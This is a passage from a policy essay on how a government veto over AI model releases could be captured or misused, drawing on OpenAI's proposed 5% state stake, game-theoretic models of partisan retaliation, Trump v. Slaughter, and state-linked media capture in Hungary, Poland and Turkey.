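Amazon may have had a commercial motive for reporting the flaw in Fable 5, since its own models compete with Claude. But it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers. If it owned 15% of Anthropic and a shutdown reduced Anthropic's value by $20 billion, Amazon would lose $3 billion on its shares, plus some cloud sales. To profit from the warning, Amazon would have to make more than that in extra profit from its own models, which seems unlikely because customers could switch to OpenAI, Google or an older version of Claude instead.

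Amazon may also have had an innocent motive, since it runs a large share of the world's cloud computing and has good reason to worry about a model that helps hackers. The order doesn't establish capture either, because officials had a plausible security concern and lifted the controls within three weeks. The public evidence shows that a competitor's warning can set off a refusal, but not that Amazon was trying to damage Anthropic.

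A rival with no shares in Anthropic would have had much less to lose by complaining. Officials can't ignore such complaints, because competitors are among the few organisations able to find these flaws. But officials could run the same test on the complainant's own models and tell the accused company who complained.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

The government might also go easy on a company because it owned part of it. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put 5% of its stock into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI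 would donate its shares. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) notes that nobody had settled what voting rights the shares would carry. Those rights might not matter much, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director. The government's main interest would be financial, which could be useful to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that officials deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release would then have a stake in the outcome. A voluntary 5% stake might also ease some of the pressure from Bernie Sanders's campaign for 50%.

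The timing looked bad because the report came six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer seemed to be a "political move" to win favour. However, Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* (2026), so the delay cannot have inspired it. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release a week after the news broke, but no public evidence connects the approval to the shares. OpenAI also insisted that its rivals should contribute, which counts against the idea that it was buying special treatment. Still, an offer can improve a company's standing with officials even if it never leads to a deal.

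An unnamed source quoted by Freifeld and Alper said Anthropic had held no such talks. The company declined to comment, and nobody has given a reason for the lack of talks. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its distance from the government, since it was in court with the Pentagon at the time and had just got its models back online. It doesn't seem to object to sharing the proceeds of AI, since it has proposed investment accounts for the public.

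The idea has made little visible progress since then. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into Trump Accounts, tax-favoured investment accounts for children, while Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about giving up shares. Sacks also opposed public ownership and warned of a "corporate-government fusion" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

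In late August the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that, as of July, the White House had released no details of its discussions. No deal had become public by early December. Semafor's reporter thought the government would probably never take a stake, but added that the export controls on Anthropic could be a step towards one if Trump decided to apply pressure.

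### What a stake does to a refusal

Nat Purser of the digital-rights group Public Knowledge objected that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time", according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). To see how much this could matter, suppose that a new model would raise OpenAI's market value by $40 billion, $30 billion of it at the expense of other American developers. Suppose also that officials estimate the release would do the public $1 billion more harm than good, leaving aside any shares the government owns.

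| What the government owns | Loss on its shares if it refuses | Net gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1 billion |
| 5% of OpenAI | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
| 5% of every American developer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 50% of every American developer | $5 billion | −$4 billion |

If the government held 5% of OpenAI alone, it would be financially better off approving an OpenAI release that it would otherwise refuse. Altman's plan for equal stakes in every developer largely removes this problem, because the government would lose on the other companies most of what it gained on OpenAI. Equal stakes would also give it less reason to favour one company over another. But they would still give it an incentive to approve releases, and at 50% that incentive would be strong. Sanders wants his fund to be able to stop harmful decisions, but its holding is so large that the fund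 would lose a lot of money by stopping them.

Officials have some reason to count the money, since it would belong to the public. But the people harmed by a dangerous release may not be the ones who benefit from the shares, and people in other countries would get nothing. Officials can also watch the share price fall on the day they refuse a release, but they may never find out whether the refusal prevented a disaster. The price would matter even more because AI companies are unlikely to pay ordinary dividends for a very long time, as Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor.

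A better objection is that the government already has a large financial interest in these companies. It taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gains from a successful release without owning any shares, and adding a 5% stake may not change its behaviour much. But the tax rate is the same for every company, so the Treasury has little reason to care which developer wins unless it owns a stake in only one of them.

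Congress could make the government's shares non-voting, which would stop officials from using them to run the company but leave the incentive to protect their value. Keeping the shares away from whoever exercises the veto would help more. The Commerce Department both holds the government's stake in Intel and decides which chips Intel may export.

### Strict approval without a cartel

Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates how much safety rules reduce competition. San Francisco's restaurants have to follow food and labour rules, which big chains probably find easier to comply with, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than starting a frontier developer, and restaurants don't need inspectors to approve each new dish before they serve it.

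Drug approval is a closer match. Companies need approval for each new drug, and trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Small firms still develop many drugs, but they often sell them to a large company before the final trials. Strict approval therefore leaves room for newcomers while giving large firms an advantage late in development.

The risk of capture depends as much on what officials may consider as on how strict they are. The Civil Aeronautics Board could turn away a new airline because it thought existing carriers served the route well enough, so those carriers had reason to argue that they did. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, judges whether an aircraft is safe. In 1978 Congress took away the board's power over routes but kept the safety rules, and new airlines soon appeared. A veto over AI models would be harder to capture if the law let officials consider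 only a model's danger, not whether the country needed another developer.

Exempting small developers also helps, and the thresholds in Anthropic's proposal would exempt nearly all of them. But a challenger large enough to threaten Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to go through the process, which those companies would already have been through many times.

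## What a change of government does to a veto

An AI company that wins over one president may have to start again with the next, and a president who builds up a veto over developers will eventually hand it to someone else. Some think this rotation restrains whoever holds the veto, because a party that misuses it can expect the same treatment from its rivals. Others think rotation encourages each party to use the veto while it can, because holding back would not stop its rivals from using it later. In Poland, for example, the parties that won power in 2023 replaced the heads of many state companies.

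### When the threat of retaliation works

A small repeated game with invented numbers shows when each claim holds. Two parties compete for office, and the winner of each election holds the veto until the next one. A holder who misuses it gains G, and the other party loses L. Each party expects to be out of office with probability q in any later period, and values a benefit one period away only d times as much as the same benefit today. Both parties hold back at first, but once either misuses the veto, each misuses it whenever in office.

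While the truce lasts, neither party gains or loses anything. A party that breaks it gains G at once. In each later period it gains G if it is in office and loses L if it is not, so its average loss is qL − (1 − q)G. Adding up all the later periods, with weights d, d², d³ and so on, multiplies that loss by d/(1 − d). Restraint therefore holds if

G ≤ d/(1 − d) × (qL − (1 − q)G).

With G = 1, L = 2 and d = 0.8, the multiplier is 4. At q = 0.5 the right-hand side is 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, which is more than 1, so the truce holds. At q = 0.3 it is 4 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.4, so the truce fails. The threshold is q = 5/12, or about 42%. Since one party is out of power whenever the other is in, the truce breaks down once either party has more than about a 58% chance of winning each election, because the favourite would no longer want to keep it, even though the underdog would.

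*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) analyses a similar game, in which the group in power decides whether to overturn its opponent's programme. A programme that stands alone is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the other side. If both programmes stand, each side gets β. Mutual tolerance can last under the widest range of conditions when each side has an even chance of office. With d = 0.8 and even odds, β must be at least 0.6. If the two sides took turns in office, about 0.56 would be enough, because a group that overturned its opponent's programme would be certain of punishment next time.

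*Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2009) reaches a similar result for groups that compete to control an economy. It finds that frequent changes of power encourage compromise, contrary to the common idea that a stable ruling group does less damage.

The result is fragile, though. According to *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, competition between parties can restrain wasteful spending, but may have the opposite effect if governments can leave their successors with the debt. A president with a veto over AI could similarly secure benefits that outlast the term, such as a model trained to favour the president's party and still used by millions of people.

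Restraint also requires the party out of office to suffer when the holder misuses the veto. The immediate victim is a company, and the opposition may not care what happens to it. If L falls to 1, the right-hand side is zero even at q = 0.5, and the truce fails. The truce also fails if the parties are too impatient. With L = 2 and q = 0.5, d must be at least two-thirds, and a party's d might well be lower if it expects the next few years of AI development to settle who holds power for a long time.

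### A veto that helps its holder win

The relevant q is a party's chance of losing office after it has broken the truce. Suppose two parties are equally popular, but whichever holds the veto can use it to get developers to slant their models' political answers. If this cuts the holder's chance of being out of office from 0.5 to 0.3 in every later period, breaking the truce gains it 1 immediately and 4 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.4 later. The later periods now add to the gain from breaking the truce instead of punishing it. A veto that helps its holder win elections therefore removes the restraint that rotation is supposed to provide, and gives each party a reason to misuse the veto before the other does.

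*Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) argues that something similar has happened to American election rules. In its model, parties refrain from tilting elections when each can legally do the other about the same harm, but this deterrence breaks down when one side can legally do much more. American constitutional law allows parties to draw electoral districts that weaken urban voters and to pass voter ID laws that most burden poorer and minority voters. Because these groups lean heavily towards one party, rules that look neutral give the other party more scope for manipulation and less reason to fear retaliation.

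A veto over AI could be lopsided in the same way. If the heads of most developers backed one party, the other party could use it to pressure them without worrying much about what would happen to its own allies.

### Two presidents and one steel company

Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel and Trump approved it five months later, although both had at first opposed it. The case fits the idea of a veto as a prize better than the idea of mutual restraint. Biden's ban gave Trump leverage, because he could offer to lift it in return for more investment and a golden share. Trump said he worried about later presidents, but he still took the share, even though its right of consent passes to two departments when he leaves office.

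It is an imperfect test, however, because Nippon Steel had improved its terms by the time Trump approved the deal. A president honestly applying Biden's standard might have approved it too. Also, no Democratic president has yet held power over the share, so nobody knows whether one would retaliate.

### Reversals in AI policy

Federal AI policy has changed direction repeatedly since January 2025, as this selection of decisions shows.

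| Date | Decision | Effect | Whose policy it reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models | Looser | Biden's |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip in China | Tighter | Biden's |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department says it won't enforce controls on some models' weights | Looser | Biden's |
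| August 2025 | The administration agrees to license H20 sales to approved buyers | Looser | Trump's |
| 12 June 2026 | Foreigners need a licence to use two Anthropic models | Tighter | Trump's |
| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts the last of those controls | Looser | Trump's |

Half of these decisions reversed Trump's own policy. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the June 2026 restrictions were "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value developers less if officials could delay their best products.

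The turnover model treats each administration as a single player, but Trump's included both technology investors who wanted few restrictions and security officials who wanted more. Policy could swing within weeks as either group got its way. Elections do little to restrain such reversals, because no opposing party is involved.

Some evidence suggests that parties hold back for fear of what a rival would do in office. David Sacks, for example, feared that a later administration would make the 2026 order's voluntary tests compulsory. But the Commerce Department still restricted Anthropic's models under an older law. Politicians who fear a successor have good reason not to create a power, but much less reason to leave an existing one unused, since the successor will inherit it either way.

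The Defense Production Act is an example of the parties adopting each other's tactics. Many Republicans objected when Biden used it to demand information from AI developers, but a Republican administration later threatened to use a much stronger part of it against Anthropic. Nothing suggests that officials meant the threat as revenge, but if they had expected a Democratic president to follow their example and had cared about the result, they would have done better to hold back.

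### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress could try to keep either party from controlling the veto by giving it to an independent commission. It has done this with many kinds of regulation since the nineteenth century, usually by giving commissioners long terms and letting the president dismiss them only for good cause. But in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made that protection from dismissal unavailable to most regulators.

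The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to help exercise it and must be able to remove them at will. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which he considered executive work. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

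A commission that could block a company from releasing a model would almost certainly fall under the same rule, because Roberts held that any agency enforcing a law against private parties exercises executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that on the same day the court upheld similar protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its distinct historical tradition. An AI regulator has no comparable history. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts did not extend the exception to bodies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which has existed for decades.

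Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned about its effects. A business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, he wrote, but perhaps not a series of actions by several agencies that all answered to the president. Even a carefully limited veto over an AI developer would therefore be one of several powers under the president's control.

### What Congress can still do

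Congress can still require Senate approval of commissioners, set their procedures, and specify how many must take part in a decision. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a supermajority rule could force a commission's majority to win over a member from the other party.

How well this would work depends on what happens when the commission cannot agree. If it had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to block a release, a president could dismiss the two opposition members and disable the veto, but the remaining three could not use it. If developers instead needed four votes for permission to release, the same dismissals would stop every release, and the president could delay nominating replacements until a developer offered something in return. A supermajority rule therefore protects companies from coercion only if releases can go ahead by default,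 which is also more dangerous if the model is unsafe.

Such rules can also leave a commission unable to act quickly, and *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000) finds that supermajority requirements can even reduce compromise between parties that alternate in power. A president could still nominate friendly independents to the seats closed to the ruling party, if the Senate agreed.

Congress could instead separate the testing of models from the power to block their release. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished powers to investigate and inform from powers to enforce. Congress could probably set up a body whose members the president could not dismiss, to test models and report back to it. Someone answerable to the president would still decide whether to block a release, but an independent test result would be on the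 public record when they did.

Politicians may have little reason to pass such a law while they expect to keep power. In a second model, de Figueiredo finds that when one side is the clear favourite, only the underdog will insulate its policies, because rules that constrain the next government also make a programme harder for its creators to run. The best time to insulate a veto may therefore be when a party controls Congress but expects to lose it.

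An American law passed at such a moment could last a long time, since many people can block its repeal. The political scientist Terry Moe, whose theory de Figueiredo tests, notes that this protection is much weaker in parliamentary systems, where a new majority can change the law easily. A British commission would therefore depend more on the next government's willingness to leave it alone. Durability can also preserve a bad law. Gorsuch noted that Congress can give a president power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back, because the president can veto the repeal.

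### Independence and democratic control

Insulating a commissioner from changes of government removes democratic control as well as partisanship. Roberts argued that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame and whom to dismiss. Supporters of a state veto demand the same accountability from company executives, so they need a good reason to accept a commissioner whom nobody can remove for years.

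Independence does not guarantee expertise. Gorsuch recalled that William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, seemed to owe his seat mainly to his loyalty to the Republican Party, and perhaps also to his connections with lumber companies the commission had investigated.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that commissioners had never been beyond democratic control. The president chose the chair, influenced the budget and could dismiss a member who neglected the job, but could not dismiss members simply for disagreeing. The commission's priorities had also changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

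This reply is especially strong for a veto over AI. Roberts relied on voters to correct a president's mistakes, but they could hardly do so if the president made a secret deal or used the veto to influence what AI models told them before an election. The drawback of independence is that a commission could keep misjudging the technology even after losing public support.

### Waiting out a president

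Companies that expect the next government to reverse a veto can delay a project until then. Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel outlasted Biden's presidency, but Butler reports that the risk of a permanent ban still forced the company to improve its terms.

Whether a company should wait for the next government depends mostly on how fast its project loses value. Suppose the project is worth 10 today, the current government wants 5 for its consent, and there is a 60% chance that the next government, two years away, will approve it for nothing. If the project is a takeover that would still be worth 9 in two years, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, slightly more than the 5 left after paying now. A frontier model would be worth very little after two years of competition, so its developer would do better to pay. Delay is more realistic for a data centre that the company does not yet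 need, or for a sale of shares.

A developer that can't wait for a change of government has a reason to court both parties, since either might hold the veto when its next model is ready. Companies rarely explain their political strategy, so it is hard to tell how common this is. OpenAI's offer of 5% of its shares may be an example, since public ownership appeals to some politicians in both parties.

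However, if developers court both parties, this could weaken the restraint the parties place on each other. A party has more reason to fear misuse of the veto if the victim would be a close ally. If every developer does favours for whoever is in office, the opposition loses less when the government pressures one of them, and it looks forward to its own turn in office.

A statute is harder to reverse than a president's order, so companies can also ask Congress to legislate, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. A developer on good terms with the likely next president may be less keen, because a law that protected it from a hostile president would also stop a friendly one from doing it favours.

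## State shareholdings and the weakening of democracy in Hungary, Poland and Turkey

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, Law and Justice governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's AKP has governed Turkey since 2002. Each won repeated elections. Under the turnover model, a party that expects to keep winning has little reason to restrain its use of power over companies, so these countries are good places to look for misuse of that power.

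The V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of experts to score political institutions, stopped classifying Turkey as a democracy in the mid-2010s. In 2020 it judged that Hungary had become the first EU member to lose that status. Poland's scores fell a long way after 2015, but V-Dem continued to class it as a democracy, and it has partly recovered since the 2023 election.

### Hungary gives its shares away

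In 2011 Orbán's government paid the Russian company Surgutneftegas €1.88 billion for 21.2% of MOL, the national oil and gas company, which raised the state's holding to about a quarter. The state also owned a similar share of the drug maker Richter. The government then gave most of these shares away. In 2019 it gave a tenth of each company to a foundation that runs Corvinus University, and in 2020 it gave another tenth of each to the Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a college that grew into a network of schools and think tanks. In 2021 it gave more MOL shares to a foundation it had created with the company.

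The foundations' boards were full of the government's allies. Orbán's political director chaired MCC's board, and a serving minister chaired another. Trustees filled their own vacancies, and in December 2020 parliament wrote the foundations into the constitution, so that only a two-thirds majority could change their rules. Even if voters removed Orbán, his allies could therefore still control property that had recently belonged to the public. At the share price of late August 2026, MCC's tenth of MOL alone was worth roughly 410 billion forints, or €1.1 billion.

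The arrangement lasted less than five months after Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 2026 election. Parliament amended the constitution on 15 June, and a law then required foundations without university duties to give up state property by 31 August. The Budapest court struck 14 of them off its register, including MCC, according to Népszava's *Tizennégy kekvát törölt a Fővárosi Törvényszék, vége az MCC-nek*. Grica (2026), in *Megszűnik 16 alapítvány*, reported that the government valued the property returning to the state at 1,284 billion forints (about €3.5 billion), three-quarters of which had been held by three foundations. The state's voting rights in MOL rose from almost nothing to 15.24%, according to Portfolio's *Újra jelentős tulajdonos lett a magyar állam a Molban* (2026). The state also took back MCC's 10% of Richter.

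Magyar's government had a financial motive as well as a democratic one, because the foundations were an obstacle to getting EU money. Private founders could have applied to keep their foundations going under the ordinary rules, but none of those on the Budapest register did. Gondola's *A Mol nem működteti tovább a Mol Új Európa Alapítványt* (2026) reported that MOL chose to end its joint foundation and expected to recover the 42,977,996 shares it had contributed.

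This apparent success for elections depended on the size of the victory. A government with 55% of the seats would have faced trustees it could not dismiss or instruct. The repair could also put a minister in the awkward position of owning a paper that sympathises with the opposition. Molnár (2026) reported in *Kármán Andráshoz kerülhet a Mandiner kiadója és az MCC Mol- és Richter-részvénycsomagja* that the publisher of Mandiner, a weekly that had supported Orbán, might pass to the finance minister along with MCC's shares.

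### Hungary's media empire without state shares

The share transfers gave Orbán's circle money, but a foundation in which the state had no stake did more damage to public debate. In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government newspapers, websites and broadcasters donated them to the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). A merger of that size would normally need clearance from the competition authority, which would consult the Media Council, the broadcasting regulator. On 5 December Orbán signed a decree declaring the merger of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review. The Constitutional Court upheld the decree in 2020.

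Merger review is a regulatory veto, and Orbán helped his friends by exempting KESMA from it. In 2011, by contrast, the Media Council had refused to let the publishers Ringier and Axel Springer combine their Hungarian businesses. To get the deal through, they later sold some titles to an Austrian investor, whose company closed Népszabadság, the leading left-wing daily, in October 2016. Within weeks he had sold the company to a firm linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán's, and its remaining papers ended up in KESMA. In 2017 another refusal stopped the broadcaster RTL from investing in the publisher of 24.hu, a critical news site. There were respectable competition arguments for both refusals, but it is much harder to find a competition argument for blocking those deals while exempting KESMA.

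Government advertising kept friendly outlets in business in Hungary. Szeidl and Szucs, in *Media Capture through Favor Distribution* (2021), compared government and private advertising in the Hungarian press and found that the government favoured outlets with friendly owners, which reported less on its corruption scandals. Both patterns changed when an owner changed sides, as the businessman Lajos Simicska did when he fell out with Orbán in 2015. This is fairly good evidence that the advertising influenced coverage, since the same papers behaved differently under the same owner.

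KESMA is not among the 14 foundations that the Budapest court struck off. The 2026 law was meant to recover state property, and KESMA's outlets came from private donors.

The state also helped a friendly company expand in telecoms. In 2022 the technology group 4iG got 77% of Antenna Hungária, which carries the country's terrestrial broadcasts, while the state kept the rest. In January 2023, 4iG and the state together bought Vodafone's Hungarian business for 660 billion forints, then about €1.7 billion. 4iG took 51% and the state took 49%. 4iG's chairman had earlier run a company linked to Mészáros. These purchases created a risk by putting important networks in the hands of the government and its allies, but no evidence has come to light that anyone used the shareholdings to silence critics or interfere with an election.

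### An oil company buys Poland's local newspapers

The clearest example of a state-controlled company taking over independent media comes from Poland. On 7 December 2020 the oil refiner Orlen agreed to buy Polska Press from its German owner, reportedly for about 210 million zlotys. Polska Press published 20 of the country's 24 regional dailies, about 120 local weeklies and some 500 websites. Orlen's chief executive, Daniel Obajtek, a former mayor from the ruling party, said the company wanted the readers' data for its retail business. That is possible, but Orlen could have bought advertising or data without buying newspapers.

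The state owned only about 27.5% of Orlen, but that was enough for the government to decide who sat on the supervisory board. No other shareholder had a stake close to that size, and the company's articles capped most shareholders' votes at 10% but exempted the state. The supervisory board chose the managers who bought the newspapers.

The competition office approved the purchase in February 2021. Adam Bodnar, the human rights ombudsman, appealed, arguing that the office had ignored the danger to press freedom, and in April a Warsaw court suspended the approval while it considered the case. But Orlen had already completed the purchase in March, and it kept replacing managers and editors. By the end of the year, most of the regional dailies had a new editor-in-chief. The court rejected Bodnar's appeal in 2022.

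State companies could also hurt newspapers they did not own. Tadeusz Kowalski, a media economist at the University of Warsaw, tracked the companies' advertising after 2015 and found that it moved from critical titles such as Gazeta Wyborcza to pro-government weeklies, some of which had far fewer readers. Managers who owed their jobs to the ruling party could work out where to advertise without an order from a minister.

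Donald Tusk's coalition, which won the 2023 election, used the same tools to reverse some of this. It changed Orlen's leadership in early 2024, and the new managers replaced executives and many of the editors at Polska Press. Orlen also promised to sell the publisher. Press.pl's *Orlen twierdzi, że nadal chce sprzedać Polska Press* reported that the company stood by the plan but had not opened a competition for the publisher's next chief executive. ZPR Media and Wirtualna Polska were earlier among the possible buyers. Until the papers are sold, their editors work for a company controlled by whichever government is in power.

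The new government was rougher with the public broadcaster, TVP, whose news had become propaganda for Law and Justice. In 2016 Law and Justice had given control of TVP's appointments to a new council that it dominated. In December 2023 Tusk's culture minister bypassed the council by using the state's rights as sole shareholder to dismiss TVP's management. When the president vetoed TVP's funding, the minister put the company into liquidation. The Constitutional Tribunal, which Law and Justice had filled, objected, but the government denied that the tribunal was properly constituted. So a government that wanted to restore pluralism used its rights as a shareholder because the legal route was closed. Supporters can defend that as an emergency measure, but a less scrupulous government could copy it.

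### Turkey's trustees, state banks and presidential fund

In Turkey the state has mostly acquired companies by seizing them. It has mainly used the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund, which exists to protect bank customers and began by taking over the assets of failed banks' owners. In 2007 the fund seized the newspaper Sabah and the channel ATV, then sold them for $1.1 billion to Çalık Holding, the only bidder, whose chief executive was Erdoğan's son-in-law. Two state banks lent $750 million of the price.

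Appointing trustees was even quicker. In October 2015, four days before a general election, police broke into the offices of the Koza İpek group so that court-appointed trustees could take over its two television channels. After the failed coup of July 2016, emergency decrees closed 131 media outlets within two weeks. Another decree made the deposit fund the trustee of companies that prosecutors linked to the plot, and by 2017 the fund was running more than 900 companies with assets of about 40 billion lira. It managed, and sometimes sold, these businesses long before any court had reached a final verdict, though some of their owners may well have financed the movement that Turkey blames for the coup.

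Turkey's parliament created a sovereign wealth fund in August 2016, and the government moved large state holdings into it, including Ziraat Bank. Erdoğan made himself its chairman in September 2018. The fund is exempt from ordinary scrutiny by the Court of Accounts, the state's auditor. In 2020 it bought 26.2% of the mobile operator Turkcell, with privileged shares that let it nominate five of the nine directors. In 2022 it paid $1.65 billion for 55% of Türk Telekom.

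Ziraat had meanwhile helped a conglomerate close to Erdoğan buy the country's largest media group, although no arm of the state ever owned a share in the group's newspaper Hürriyet. The group belonged to Aydın Doğan's company and also included the channels Kanal D and CNN Türk. The company had been under pressure since 2009, when the authorities imposed a tax penalty of about $2.5 billion after its papers reported on a corruption case embarrassing to the government. In March 2018 Doğan agreed to sell the media business to the conglomerate, Demirören, for $916 million. Ziraat reportedly lent about $675 million of that on generous terms, although the bank never published the contract. The sale closed before the presidential election in June.

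The seizures resumed in 2025, in this order:

| Date | Channels | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Flash TV | Illegal betting |
| August 2025 | Ekotürk | Illegal betting and money laundering |
| September 2025 | Habertürk, Bloomberg HT, Show TV and three others owned by Can Holding | Fraud, smuggling, tax offences and money laundering |
| October 2025 | TELE1 | Espionage |
| October 2026 | Halk TV | Bribery, bid rigging and money laundering |

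The deposit fund took over 121 Can Holding companies in the September case. A year later the authorities decided to return 33 of them, but none of the media businesses, according to Medyascope's *Halk TV’den Habertürk’e* (2026). The trustees' term at the media group runs until 12 October 2028, several months after the next presidential election is due. One of the trustees is İbrahim Paşalı, a former columnist for the pro-government daily Yeni Şafak, whom the fund also put in charge of Flash TV, Ekotürk and Halk TV.

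Early on 14 October 2026, police raided Halk TV, a pro-opposition channel that was one of the most popular news channels in Turkey, and a trustee replaced its live broadcast with an old Turkish film. Prosecutors issued warrants for 17 people, including the chairman, Cafer Mahiroğlu, who lives in Britain and denies the accusations. Al-Monitor's *Turkey seizes opposition Halk TV as crackdown widens* (2026) reports that opposition politicians attributed the raid to a scandal over investment funds and the start of the defence case in the corruption trial of Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's jailed mayor. The Jerusalem Post's *Turkish authorities raid pro-opposition broadcaster Halk TV* reports that Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, whom a court had installed as chairman of the party İmamoğlu belonged to, had criticised the channel's coverage a few days before the raid.

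The charges against the owners might be true, and outsiders cannot check the evidence, but the trustees' later conduct is more revealing. Bianet's *Turkish government seizes control of 10 TV channels* (2026) found that some channels went on broadcasting much as before, while the pro-opposition ones effectively disappeared. At TELE1, the trustees replaced live news with documentaries and stopped publishing new stories on the website. A trustee whose job was to preserve the business during a criminal case would have no reason to do that.

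Most of TELE1's journalists resigned and started an online channel, TELE2 Haber. It closed in October 2026 because it could not afford the two million lira the broadcasting regulator wanted for a licence. The fund has also tried to sell what it seized. Cumhuriyet's *TMSF satışa çıkarmıştı* (2026) reported that it halted a tender for TELE1 in June. It sold Flash TV to a company that plans to turn it into an entertainment channel, according to *Türkiye'nin köklü televizyon kanalı satıldı! İşte yeni sahibi* (2026).

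### Ownership, appointment and veto

These governments used several different powers over companies, and a bare veto would have been enough for only some of the steps.

| Step | Power the government used | Could a bare veto have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving MOL and Richter shares to allies | Ownership, though not a majority | No |
| Buying Polska Press | Control of Orlen's board through a minority stake | No |
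| Replacing its editors | Orlen's full ownership of the publisher | No |
| Moving state companies' advertising | Appointment of their managers | No |
| Lending for the Doğan sale | Control of a state-owned bank | No |
| Creating KESMA | Exemption from merger review | Yes, by approving the merger |
| Keeping RTL out of 24.hu's publisher | Refusal under merger rules | Yes |
| Taking Halk TV off the air | Criminal investigation and trustees | Not by this route, though refusing a licence could have had the same result |
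| Closing TELE2 Haber | A licence and its fee | Yes |

Majority ownership mattered least often, but it mattered most in the companies at the end of the chain of control, which dismissed editors or made loans. Higher up the chain, the state needed only enough votes to choose the directors, which took about 27% at Orlen and 26% plus special rights at Turkcell. Lawyers who measure state control by the size of the shareholding would have missed it at both companies.

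A veto was most useful for choosing who owned the media. A government that can refuse buyers it dislikes and approve or exempt its friends does not have to buy anything itself. If owners want to sell, it can wait for a bid it likes. But a veto cannot supply the money or make a reluctant owner sell. Hungary relied on rich allies for the money and Turkey on state banks, and the tax penalty helped push Doğan to sell.

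Turkey also offers limited evidence of how much control a golden share gives a government. The Treasury has held one in Türk Telekom since the company's privatisation in 2005, with a veto over some changes to its articles and share transfers. Turkey's wealth fund bought 55% of the company even though the state already had this veto. The fund may have done so mainly to help the banks that had taken over the shares when the previous owner defaulted, so the purchase doesn't prove that the veto was too weak. Still, the golden share plays almost no part in accounts of how Erdoğan's government gained control of the media.

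None of these sources concerns AI, but the same division of powers applies to AI developers. A veto over sales would let a government keep a developer away from owners it disliked until an ally made an offer. A veto over releases would let it favour allied companies, much as Orbán's government favoured KESMA by exempting it from merger review. Neither veto would let officials dismiss the engineers who decide how a model answers political questions, as Orlen dismissed editors. For that, they would need the right to appoint directors, or they would have to use affirmative leverage to make the company change its own staff. A golden share with a board seat is therefore closer to the Polish case than one without.

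### Whether the courts weakened first

In Hungary and Poland, governments weakened the courts first and gained control of companies later, the reverse of the order we would expect if state shareholdings caused backsliding. Fidesz cut back the powers of Hungary's Constitutional Court in 2010, enlarged it from 11 judges to 15, and adopted a new constitution in 2011 without the opposition's support. KESMA and the share transfers came seven to ten years later. Law and Justice attacked Poland's Constitutional Tribunal within weeks of taking office in 2015, and Orlen bought Polska Press five years later.

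Weaker courts also help explain why the later steps succeeded. By the time KESMA's exemption reached Hungary's Constitutional Court, Fidesz's parliamentary majorities had chosen the court's judges. In Turkey, the government suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors the day after the coup attempt, then began seizing companies in large numbers. The remaining judges knew the same might happen to them if they ruled against the government.

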